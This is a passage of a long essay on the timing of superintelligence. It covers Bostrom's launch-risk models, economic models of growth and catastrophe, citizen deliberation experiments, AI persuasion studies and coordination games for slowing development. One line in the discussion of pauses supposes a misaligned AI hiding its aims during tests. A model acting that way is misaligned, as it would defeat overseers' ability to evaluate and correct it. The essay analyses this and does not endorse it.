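Discounting future years makes waiting more attractive because most of the benefit of superintelligence comes centuries later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If safety never improved and life were no better after the launch, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 44%. The paper's 97% figure therefore assumes that people care about their lives in the year 3000 as much as about next year.

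Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion is mild. He takes it from health economics research on how people value extra years of life. A person with his middle value would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as much remaining life, measured in discounted years, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were below about 40%. With the highest value he tests, the limit is about 36%. Many people would probably refuse at a much lower risk of death, and would want to wait longer than the table suggests. Even after the waits in the table's last row, people would launch with a roughly 18–21% risk that everyone dies.

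People's interests also conflict in ways these averages don't show. In the simplified version, with risk starting at 50% and *r* at 0.10, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait over 12 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are poor or ill have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. An old person might accept a delay for a grandchild's sake, but younger people might want an earlier launch for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

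### Before and after AGI exists

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate and developers could launch at any time. Bostrom then separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a year of the pause to be more useful than a year before AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and get its help. The easiest improvements would come first, so progress would later slow.

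In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two fastest stages. The risk would be about 39% when AGI arrived and 20% at launch.

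Bostrom also considers what people in the same scenario should do if they could bring AGI forward. They would do best to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than under the usual course of development with no pause. They would accept six percentage points more risk, for a total of about 26% at launch, to avoid five years of waiting. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

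Plan A also delays superintelligence at a stage when AI can already help with safety research, but it forecasts that this research will take years, while Bostrom's scenario gets most of the benefit in sixteen months. His advice depends on these rates of progress, which nobody has measured. If a misaligned AI could hide its aims during tests, having the finished system might help much less than he assumes. There would then be little reason to hurry through the years before AGI. His advice also requires that someone can hold back a finished system for over a year, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire.

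The best launch date would also change as people learned more. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers test it as safety improves. In the scenario with five years until AGI, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow some launches to happen sooner. Committing to a fixed date, early or late, would give up the advantage of adjusting to test results.

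### Objections to the calculation

Many readers objected that the analysis left out future people. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying on its own. He had planned a second analysis that counted future generations, but set it aside and says he may never write it.

Even a small concern for future people would allow a much longer wait. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the simplified version, with risk starting at 50% and *r* at 0.10, that would allow a wait of about 19 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 20%. The models calculate the best date for existing people, but waiting somewhat longer harms those people fairly little and makes extinction much less likely.

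Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk mean the expected share of people who die. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. The first seems even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, since the 3% who survive the second could have children.

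Bostrom replied that the model shows when launching raises life expectancy, but not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The inequality is a real difference between the two cases. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because people who launched a dangerous system would also be acting.

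Critics also complained that the main calculations leave out life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom does examine a variation in which death rates fall as soon as AGI exists, reaching the level he expects after a successful launch. The best pause in the five-year scenario then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Replying to critics, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, and added that it has been slow so far.

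This objection matters a great deal for proposals such as Plan A, which would let AI keep improving medicine during the delay. Suppose AI short of superintelligence quickly reduced people's yearly chance of dying from 2.5% to 0.5%. In the simplified version with *r* at 0.10, the best wait would grow from 9 years to over 23, and the risk at launch would fall from 20% to about 5%. The case for launching superintelligence soon is therefore strongest if nothing less powerful can produce the cures.

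In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom can influence policy with these results and still disown them by pointing out that he considered only existing people. Häggström also thinks the models measure people's wellbeing but ignore most of their preferences. He cares about future generations, for instance, and doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. In his view, at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

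Bostrom told other critics that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia, so a person-affecting view may describe actual politics better than an impersonal one. That may be true, but people who care little about the distant future can still care whether humanity has one. The paper also warns that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström's demand for consent has a problem too, because a majority could vote for a delay that some dying patients would never have agreed to. Still, unlike extinction, a delay leaves later voters free to change their minds.

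### Counting future generations

The simplified formula also gives how long to wait if the aim is for humanity to survive. Ordinary deaths are still bad on this view, but they don't prevent later generations from benefiting, so *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, AI risk starts at 50%, and *r* is 0.10, people should wait 39 years, until AI risk falls to about 1%. If only existing people count, they should wait 9 years, until it falls to 20%.

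Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied the same trade-off between the danger from AI and the other dangers it could help prevent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival would rationally accept larger risks, so better safety techniques could do harm if they led such people to launch sooner.

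*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. The rule doesn't account for how much a delay would reduce AI risk. If AI risk were 50% but no amount of research could reduce it, a delay would only prolong our exposure to other threats.

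Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* took an impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion about delay. It estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Even if they were all ordinary biological humans, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean about a hundred trillion fewer human lives. Because the stars will last for billions of years, however, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny proportion of the total, while extinction loses nearly all of it, so the argument for speed is weaker than the number of lives lost per second makes it look.

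If a civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose roughly 1% of its future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much. Bostrom therefore argued that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety before speed. He noted that those who count only existing people have more reason to care about speed as well, a case he worked out in detail in 2026.

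The ten-million-year figure covers only the loss from starting later, not the dangers people would face while waiting. If other threats had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, about ten years of waiting would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk. In theory, Ord's long reflection avoids this problem because it would begin only once existential risk is low.

### Progress that brings the end closer

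Ord later questioned whether faster progress is good for humanity overall, even if it makes every year better. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines all progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, happening one year earlier. Quality of life has generally risen over time, so people would be better off each year than without the change. But humanity will end someday, and Ord shows that the value of the change depends on what causes the end.

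Suppose humanity has five years left, in which quality of life would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total is 15.

- **An asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date.** If progress moves forward by a year, the five years have values of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The total rises to 20, because people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 6.
- **A dangerous invention ends humanity.** Moving progress forward also brings the invention forward by a year. People live through only four years, worth 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total falls to 14, because they have skipped a year and gained nothing in its place.

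Ord argues that historical evidence about rising living standards can't settle whether progress is good, because all of it comes from before humanity's end. Progress could bring that end sooner through wars with new weapons or the exhaustion of resources, but it wouldn't change the date of a natural disaster or the death of the Sun. Ord doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad.

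In the example, faster progress gains 5 points if the date of humanity's end is fixed and loses 1 point if progress brings it forward. If both were equally likely, the average result would be a gain of 2 points. Faster progress would be worthwhile unless the chance that it brings the end forward were above five in six. Someone who expects life to become far better than it is now could therefore support faster progress while thinking it will probably bring humanity's end forward. That argument would fail if faster progress also made it more likely that humanity ended early, instead of just moving the same end to an earlier date.

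AI may speed up some kinds of progress more than others. Laws and moral debate would probably speed up less than research. Ord accepts that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others could be valuable, but that would be a better argument for speeding up moral and institutional progress than for speeding up technology. If advancing everything together were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything.

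### Growth and danger in economic models

Three of the main economic models of the trade-off between growth and catastrophic risk are in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Their recommendations differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

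| Model | Source of danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Every year of using AI carries the same risk of extinction | Use AI for a limited time, depending on how much people value extra income |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Risk depends on the level of technology and falls with spending on safety | Usually, grow quickly through the dangerous period |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | A new technology may prove harmful after some users can no longer give it up | Adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs |

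In one of Jones's examples, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Another year of using AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). They value it at six times to begin with, and at more as they get richer. If each doubling of income brings the same benefit, they should use AI for about 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of about 33%. If each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

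The assumption about income greatly changes the result, because rich people have less to gain from more consumption but just as much reason to stay alive. Bostrom notes in his survey of this research that people should accept a much higher total risk if AI also saves lives. Here too, the case for moving fast depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell consider a period in which technology is powerful enough to destroy humanity but people aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. They usually favour speed because it shortens this period. For example, if the period lasts 100 years and carries a 0.5% risk each year, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. Shortening it to 50 years raises the chance to about 78%. Faster growth also makes people willing to spend more on safety, because they have less need for extra consumption and a better future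 to protect.

Acceleration reduces total risk if the danger comes from time spent at a certain level of technology, but not if each invention carries a one-time risk when people first use it. In that case, faster progress would only bring the risks closer together. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that sufficiently bad policy, or enough risk from acceleration itself, could reverse their result. A race to superintelligence could produce both, because companies might cut spending on safety to stay ahead and governments might not have time to correct them.

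Acemoglu and Lensman are more cautious because in their model some industries become too dependent on a technology to stop using it, even after it causes a disaster. Waiting lets society learn whether the technology is dangerous while fewer industries depend on it. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This applies the option-value argument for delaying permanent choices to technology adoption.

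### Waiting for better goals

In Bostrom's timing models, people wait so that AI will be safer. Quality of life after a successful launch is the same whenever the launch happens, so even a century of excellent debate about long-run goals would have no value in these models. Supporters of the long reflection expect that debate to make the future better, so modeling their argument would require another term for that improvement.

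Suppose that deliberation raises the value of life after a successful launch by a proportion *v* each year. This partly makes up for the people who die while they wait. The launch condition in the simplified version becomes

*p* = (*m* − *v*)/(*m* − *v* + *r*)

With *m* at 0.025, *r* at 0.10 and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about 9 years. If deliberation makes the future 1% better each year, the best wait grows to about 13 years and the risk at launch falls from 20% to 13%. At 2% a year, the wait grows to over 23 years. At 2.5% or more, the best choice is to keep waiting for as long as deliberation keeps improving the future that quickly, even if AI is already perfectly safe.

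The effect is much stronger when future generations are counted. If the only loss from waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, deliberation has to improve the future by only 0.1% a year to justify continuing. In MacAskill's example, the value of the future rises from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible, an improvement of one quarter. Leaving aside any gain in safety, that improvement would justify waiting up to about 9 years for people alive today, or about 220 years for humanity as a whole.

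None of the models above includes this term. Acemoglu and Lensman's comes closest because waiting improves later decisions, but people in it learn only whether a technology is harmful. MacAskill's calculation includes the value of the future but has no dates. Ord counts better values as part of progress, but he moves all progress forward together, so he can't represent a society that delays technology while its values improve.

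Even with the extra term, deliberation is a reason to delay the launch only if the launch would lock something in. Otherwise, people could launch and continue the debate afterwards. *v* therefore depends on both how much the launch would lock in and how much people would learn by waiting.

Delay could also lower the value of the future. Years of argument might deepen political divisions or give a few companies and governments more control over the eventual decision. If the value of the future fell by 1% a year, the best wait in the same example would shrink from 9 years to less than 7, and people would launch with a 26% risk of extinction instead of 20%.

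## Whether deliberation leads to better goals

How long people should deliberate before accelerating technology with AI depends partly on how quickly deliberation improves their goals. Nobody has measured this rate, partly because "better goals" can mean several things.

A goal might be better because it is closer to the moral truth, if there is one. It might be more stable, so that people would still hold it after hearing more arguments. Or it might be more acceptable to the people it affects. For example, to find out whether a rule that divides the galaxies equally among nations is stable, researchers could give its supporters the best objections and ask years later whether they still support it. To find out whether the rule is acceptable, they would have to ask people in every country, including those with the most to lose.

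Neither result would show that the rule was just, any more than lasting agreement among slave owners made slavery right. If people with very different starting points independently reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence of moral truth, though they could also share a bias. The experiments so far mostly measure acceptability, and a few measure stability.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

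Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that even people with plenty of time, information and superintelligent advice probably wouldn't come to agree on what makes the future good and then act on it.

People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement would be harder once everyone had plenty of them and advanced technology could separate pleasure from the other things people value.

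Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the US government had pushed hard for the Church to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles, a slight difference in direction would put them far apart. Present agreement is therefore weak evidence of future agreement. The comparison doesn't show that reflection drives people apart, because good arguments might lead them to similar views.

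A stronger argument for doubting that deliberation leads to better goals applies whether or not there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, most people may find them very strange. People might then learn them and not care, or avoid learning them, much as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no such facts, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best, including some that nobody has had yet.

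Superintelligent advisers would help settle factual disputes, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people would choose their own advisers, and politicians today mostly choose ones who share their outlook. People might also ignore the advice. Someone may suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend their money on strangers, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

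Philosophers have reflected on these questions more than most people, and they still disagree. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 of them. Roughly 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% towards deontology (which starts from duties), and 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). They agreed more on some practical questions, with about three quarters thinking capital punishment was wrong, though they were split over eating meat. People can therefore reach the same policy from different theories. But philosophers share much of their education, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they are right.

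These arguments make full agreement unlikely, but deliberation could be valuable without it. *Convergence and Compromise* made MacAskill more hopeful. He used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would be worth less than 1% of what it could be, and he now says 5–10%. Even a modest improvement could justify waiting several years, and people might achieve that just by correcting factual mistakes and ruling out a few terrible options.

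### Bargaining where agreement fails

People who never agree may still be able to trade. If Annie cares about litter and Bob cares about recycling, Bob can stop littering in return for Annie starting to recycle, and both will think the world has improved. Forethought thinks that if only a narrow range of futures would be near-best, such bargaining is the most likely way to reach one.

Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia that would fit inside the Milky Way, and the other 1% want as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If everyone received an equal share of the galaxies, the minority could achieve only about 1% of what it wanted. If the majority kept the Milky Way and gave up the rest, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. If the minority didn't mind when it received its share, the majority could ask for something in return, such as more goods for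 people alive now.

Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions might each want every galaxy for the worship of a different god. Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gave her what she wanted. Even if few people carried out such threats, the suffering could cancel out much of the good in the future. Trade also can't advance a moral view that nobody with power holds.

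Before bargaining, people would need rules against threats and some protection for minorities, but not a shared goal. They might also do better to bargain early. Most people today could satisfy many of their wishes with a modest increase in wealth. Once they are extremely rich, they may want more galaxies, which would make them harder to satisfy. This is a reason to negotiate before accelerating technology, even if waiting would make nobody wiser. But an early deal would reflect today's balance of power and today's mistakes.

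### What happened when citizens deliberated

Researchers have mainly tested organised deliberation on questions of current policy. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision.

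One of the largest was America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed four days of discussion in Dallas, while a control group of 844 only answered the questions. The Dallas participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of these, and the two parties' average views moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. Support for some of the most hardline immigration proposals and the most ambitious plans for redistribution changed by about 40 percentage points.

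Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the changes in policy views had largely disappeared by July 2020, compared with the control group, after ten months that included a bitter election campaign. Voting intentions still differed a year after the event, with a gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump of 28 points among participants and about 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to participants having become more engaged in politics.

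Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter much if the effects of deliberation fade when the purpose is to advise a government, because the most useful opinion is the one people hold while the arguments are fresh. That seems reasonable for a vote on a tax, but it is less reassuring for an irreversible decision, which participants might regret within a year.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had a more lasting result. Between November 2016 and April 2017, its 99 members, chosen to reflect the population and chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and 64% of those voting favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then considered the issue, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters approved removing the ban. The assembly gave politicians a way to approach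 a subject they had avoided. But public opinion had already been moving towards allowing abortion, so nobody can say how much the assembly changed the result.

An assembly can also deliberate carefully without its recommendation being adopted. In 2004, about 160 citizens of British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, but it failed because the government had required 60%.

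### AI as a mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could make such discussions quicker and easier to organise. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
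2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines these rankings as if it were holding an election.
3. The participants rank the best statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system produces revised statements, and the participants choose again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and a human mediator's 44% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The revised statements gave minority opinions 36% of the weight, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average.

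The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scored 20 and one split four to one scored 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups. When participants only read and rated each other's opinions, the score didn't change. Groups converged similarly when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the method may matter more than the AI.

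Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs could agree on a mistaken statement. The researchers surveyed participants immediately before and after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted. Online mediation also loses much of the personal contact that Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* describes as central to democracy.

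Members of the public have also helped write rules for AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow them. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote on each other's statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that such platforms can include very large numbers of people but may not capture the reasons for their votes.

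These results support using deliberation for questions such as how long to ban claims on other star systems, where delegates could read briefing papers, question experts and review the ban later. The results are much weaker evidence for using it to decide what humanity should do with the galaxies over the next million years. People can draw on their own lives when they discuss abortion or wages, but nobody has experience of being a digital mind. There are also no experts on the best possible future who could correct the participants, and no later results that would show whether they chose well.

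### Moral change without debate

Much of the moral change that people now regard as progress came from conflict as well as argument. Britain pressed other countries to abolish slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing a war. Workers, women and racial minorities won better treatment through strikes, protests and political movements. Debate among the powerful alone might never have produced these changes.

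Practice can also correct moral mistakes. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of thinking before settling space, suggests that AI could eventually do more reflection in a few years than humans could in a thousand. One reader replied that people who reason for too long without testing their conclusions in the world will accumulate errors. For example, if each step in an argument is 95% reliable, all 20 steps of a chain have only about a 36% chance of being right. Separate arguments for the same conclusion would make it more reliable, but an AI that did a thousand years of reasoning in a few years would still have little time to test its conclusions. The risk of accumulating errors is therefore an argument for learning goals by acting, even when AI does the philosophy.

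Discussion can also make people more extreme. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal, and most of the conservatives became more conservative. America in One Room, which used mixed groups, moderators and balanced information, had the opposite effect. A country that deliberated alone about the future might therefore behave more like the Colorado groups than the mixed ones.

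### AI that argues for a side

The Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that everyone in a group can support. A similar language model can also be used to argue for one side, and it is very good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's views, compared with a non-political conversation, and how much further the AI moved them.

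| Human persuaders | Effect on views | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still did better. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with less than 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

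The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

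This is a serious problem for deliberation with AI advisers, because participants could come away feeling well informed but be wrong. Whoever supplied the AI could also decide which positions it would defend. An assembly could reduce the danger by limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies, having independent experts check its claims, and using several competing systems. These measures would not help much if one company or government controlled both the systems and the experts.

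When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Slow decisions therefore have some protection against a single persuasive conversation. A one-month convention would have less, because delegates might vote before the effect wore off. The experiments didn't test people who talked to the same AI every day, and for them the effect might not fade at all.

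### Who takes part

A decision about the whole future affects people whom no assembly so far has included. An assembly of 200 people chosen at random from the world's population would have about 36 members from India, 34 from China, eight from the United States and one or two from the UK. But in the convention MacAskill proposes, the United States would probably make the final decision.

Deliberation would tend to favor people with more resources, because those who can't afford a week away from work are less likely to come and the best-resourced groups can prepare more. AI mediation could make participation cheaper, but it could also introduce a new bias. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. The group statements it writes would then represent those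 people less accurately, even if the system gave everyone's predicted ranking equal weight.

Future generations can't take part in the deliberation. Somebody could speak for them, but would have to guess what they will value, and the decision itself will partly determine who exists. Leaving them options is easier to defend than claiming to know what they would want.

Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, but their makers could determine what they said. Forethought notes that developers could design minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, and that this might still be wrong. Asking the minds whether they were content would not settle whether it was wrong. Forethought recommends explicitly temporary rules on AI rights, because nobody yet knows enough to make permanent ones.

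### What polls on the pace of AI show

Americans say in polls that they prefer caution on AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also found a preference for caution.

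Gallup asked people to weigh safety and data security against speed, but didn't mention that a slower pace might delay a cure for cancer or help China catch up. A question that mentioned only cures and China would probably have produced a different answer. Polls like this measure people's first reactions, which matter in a democracy because voters act on them. But after four days of deliberation in Dallas, some groups' support for major policies had changed by 40 points. Finding out what people would think about the pace of AI after hearing both sides would require a deliberative poll on it, preferably in more than one country.

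### How long useful deliberation takes

Most of the successful cases took much less time than the long reflection would, though turning advice into law took longer than the discussions themselves.

| Case | Time spent deliberating | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | About 15 minutes per question | A statement that most of a small group could support |
| America in One Room | Four days | Large changes in policy views, mostly gone after ten months |
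| Irish Citizens' Assembly | Five weekends over five months | A change to the constitution about a year later |
| British Columbia's assembly | Most of a year | A proposal that narrowly failed in a referendum |
| US rules for allocating donated kidneys | Repeated consultations over about 20 years | A new system that weighs ten factors |

The kidney case described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* shows how slow deliberation can be, even on a narrow question with plenty of expert knowledge. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but an intelligence explosion could be over long before such a process finished.

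In a month, a few hundred well-prepared people could compare specific proposals, such as two versions of a temporary ban on space claims, but there would not be time to repeat the Irish process, in which the public also argued and voted. Ten years would allow several rounds with different participants, and time to check whether people still agreed with earlier conclusions. AI could fit much more reasoning into the same period, and Forethought suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Reviews of those laws would then keep pace with AI's reasoning, but people would still need time to follow it.

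No experiment comes close to testing whether centuries of deliberation would improve goals further. Participants in Dallas lost most of their new policy views within ten months. People engaged in a long reflection would also have to pass their conclusions on to others who had never heard the original arguments. Each generation would need to repeat much of the deliberation, and some might reach different answers.

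## Whether development can be slowed while people deliberate

Deliberating first helps only if someone can slow development in the meantime. That is hard even when developers want to slow down, because a company that does so alone may be overtaken by a rival.

### The problem of slowing down alone

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the result's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

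| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each value a joint slowdown at 4, racing while the other slows down at 3, a joint race at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. Each developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow down. If A thinks B is 80% likely to slow down, slowing down is worth 3.2 on average to A and racing is worth 2.8. At 60%, slowing down is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. The break-even point is two thirds. If each developer thinks the other is less likely than that to slow down, both race and get 2, although both would prefer a joint slowdown.

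Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse. In that game, a company does best by racing while its rival slows down. If that outcome were worth 5 to A instead of 3, A would do better by racing whatever B did, and trusting B would make no difference. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins describes a game of this kind.

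If both developers fear disaster, the second game can turn back into the first. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 5, unless its own AI causes a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Once the chance of disaster is above 20%, racing alone is worth less than the 4 it would get from a joint slowdown. At 40%, racing alone is worth 3, as in the table. But both developers have to believe the chance is above 20%. If B puts it at 5%, B still values racing alone at 4.75 and will race, so A's best response is to race too.

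Rivals need less trust to slow down if they can check on each other. A developer that can check on its rival every month risks only about a month's progress by slowing first, and can speed up again if the rival cheats. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks such checks are feasible between countries. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise his argument, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. He urges engineers to start building and testing these devices, so the method isn't ready to use.

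A large lead makes it less harmful to slow down alone. If A could slow down by itself and still finish first, that might be worth 2.5 to A instead of 0, and slowing would be A's best choice whatever B did. In the first game, B would then want to slow down too. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also notes that nobody can tell who is ahead now, and that any lead is a matter of months. A lead may be more useful between countries than it looks. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so the United States would also slow China by slowing itself. He proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

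Even companies that trusted each other might worry that a joint pause would break competition law, since competition authorities exist to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. An article in Lawfare makes the same point about a coordinated pause, and quotes one leading developer saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Governments could remove this legal obstacle fairly easily by saying which agreements they would allow.

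The financial risk of a slowdown is harder to deal with. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and about a third of American wealth is in those shares. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, which would be bad conditions for debating the long-run future.

### Four earlier attempts

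In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. No law required a pause, but researchers in universities and industry stopped, and Berg later described compliance as universal.

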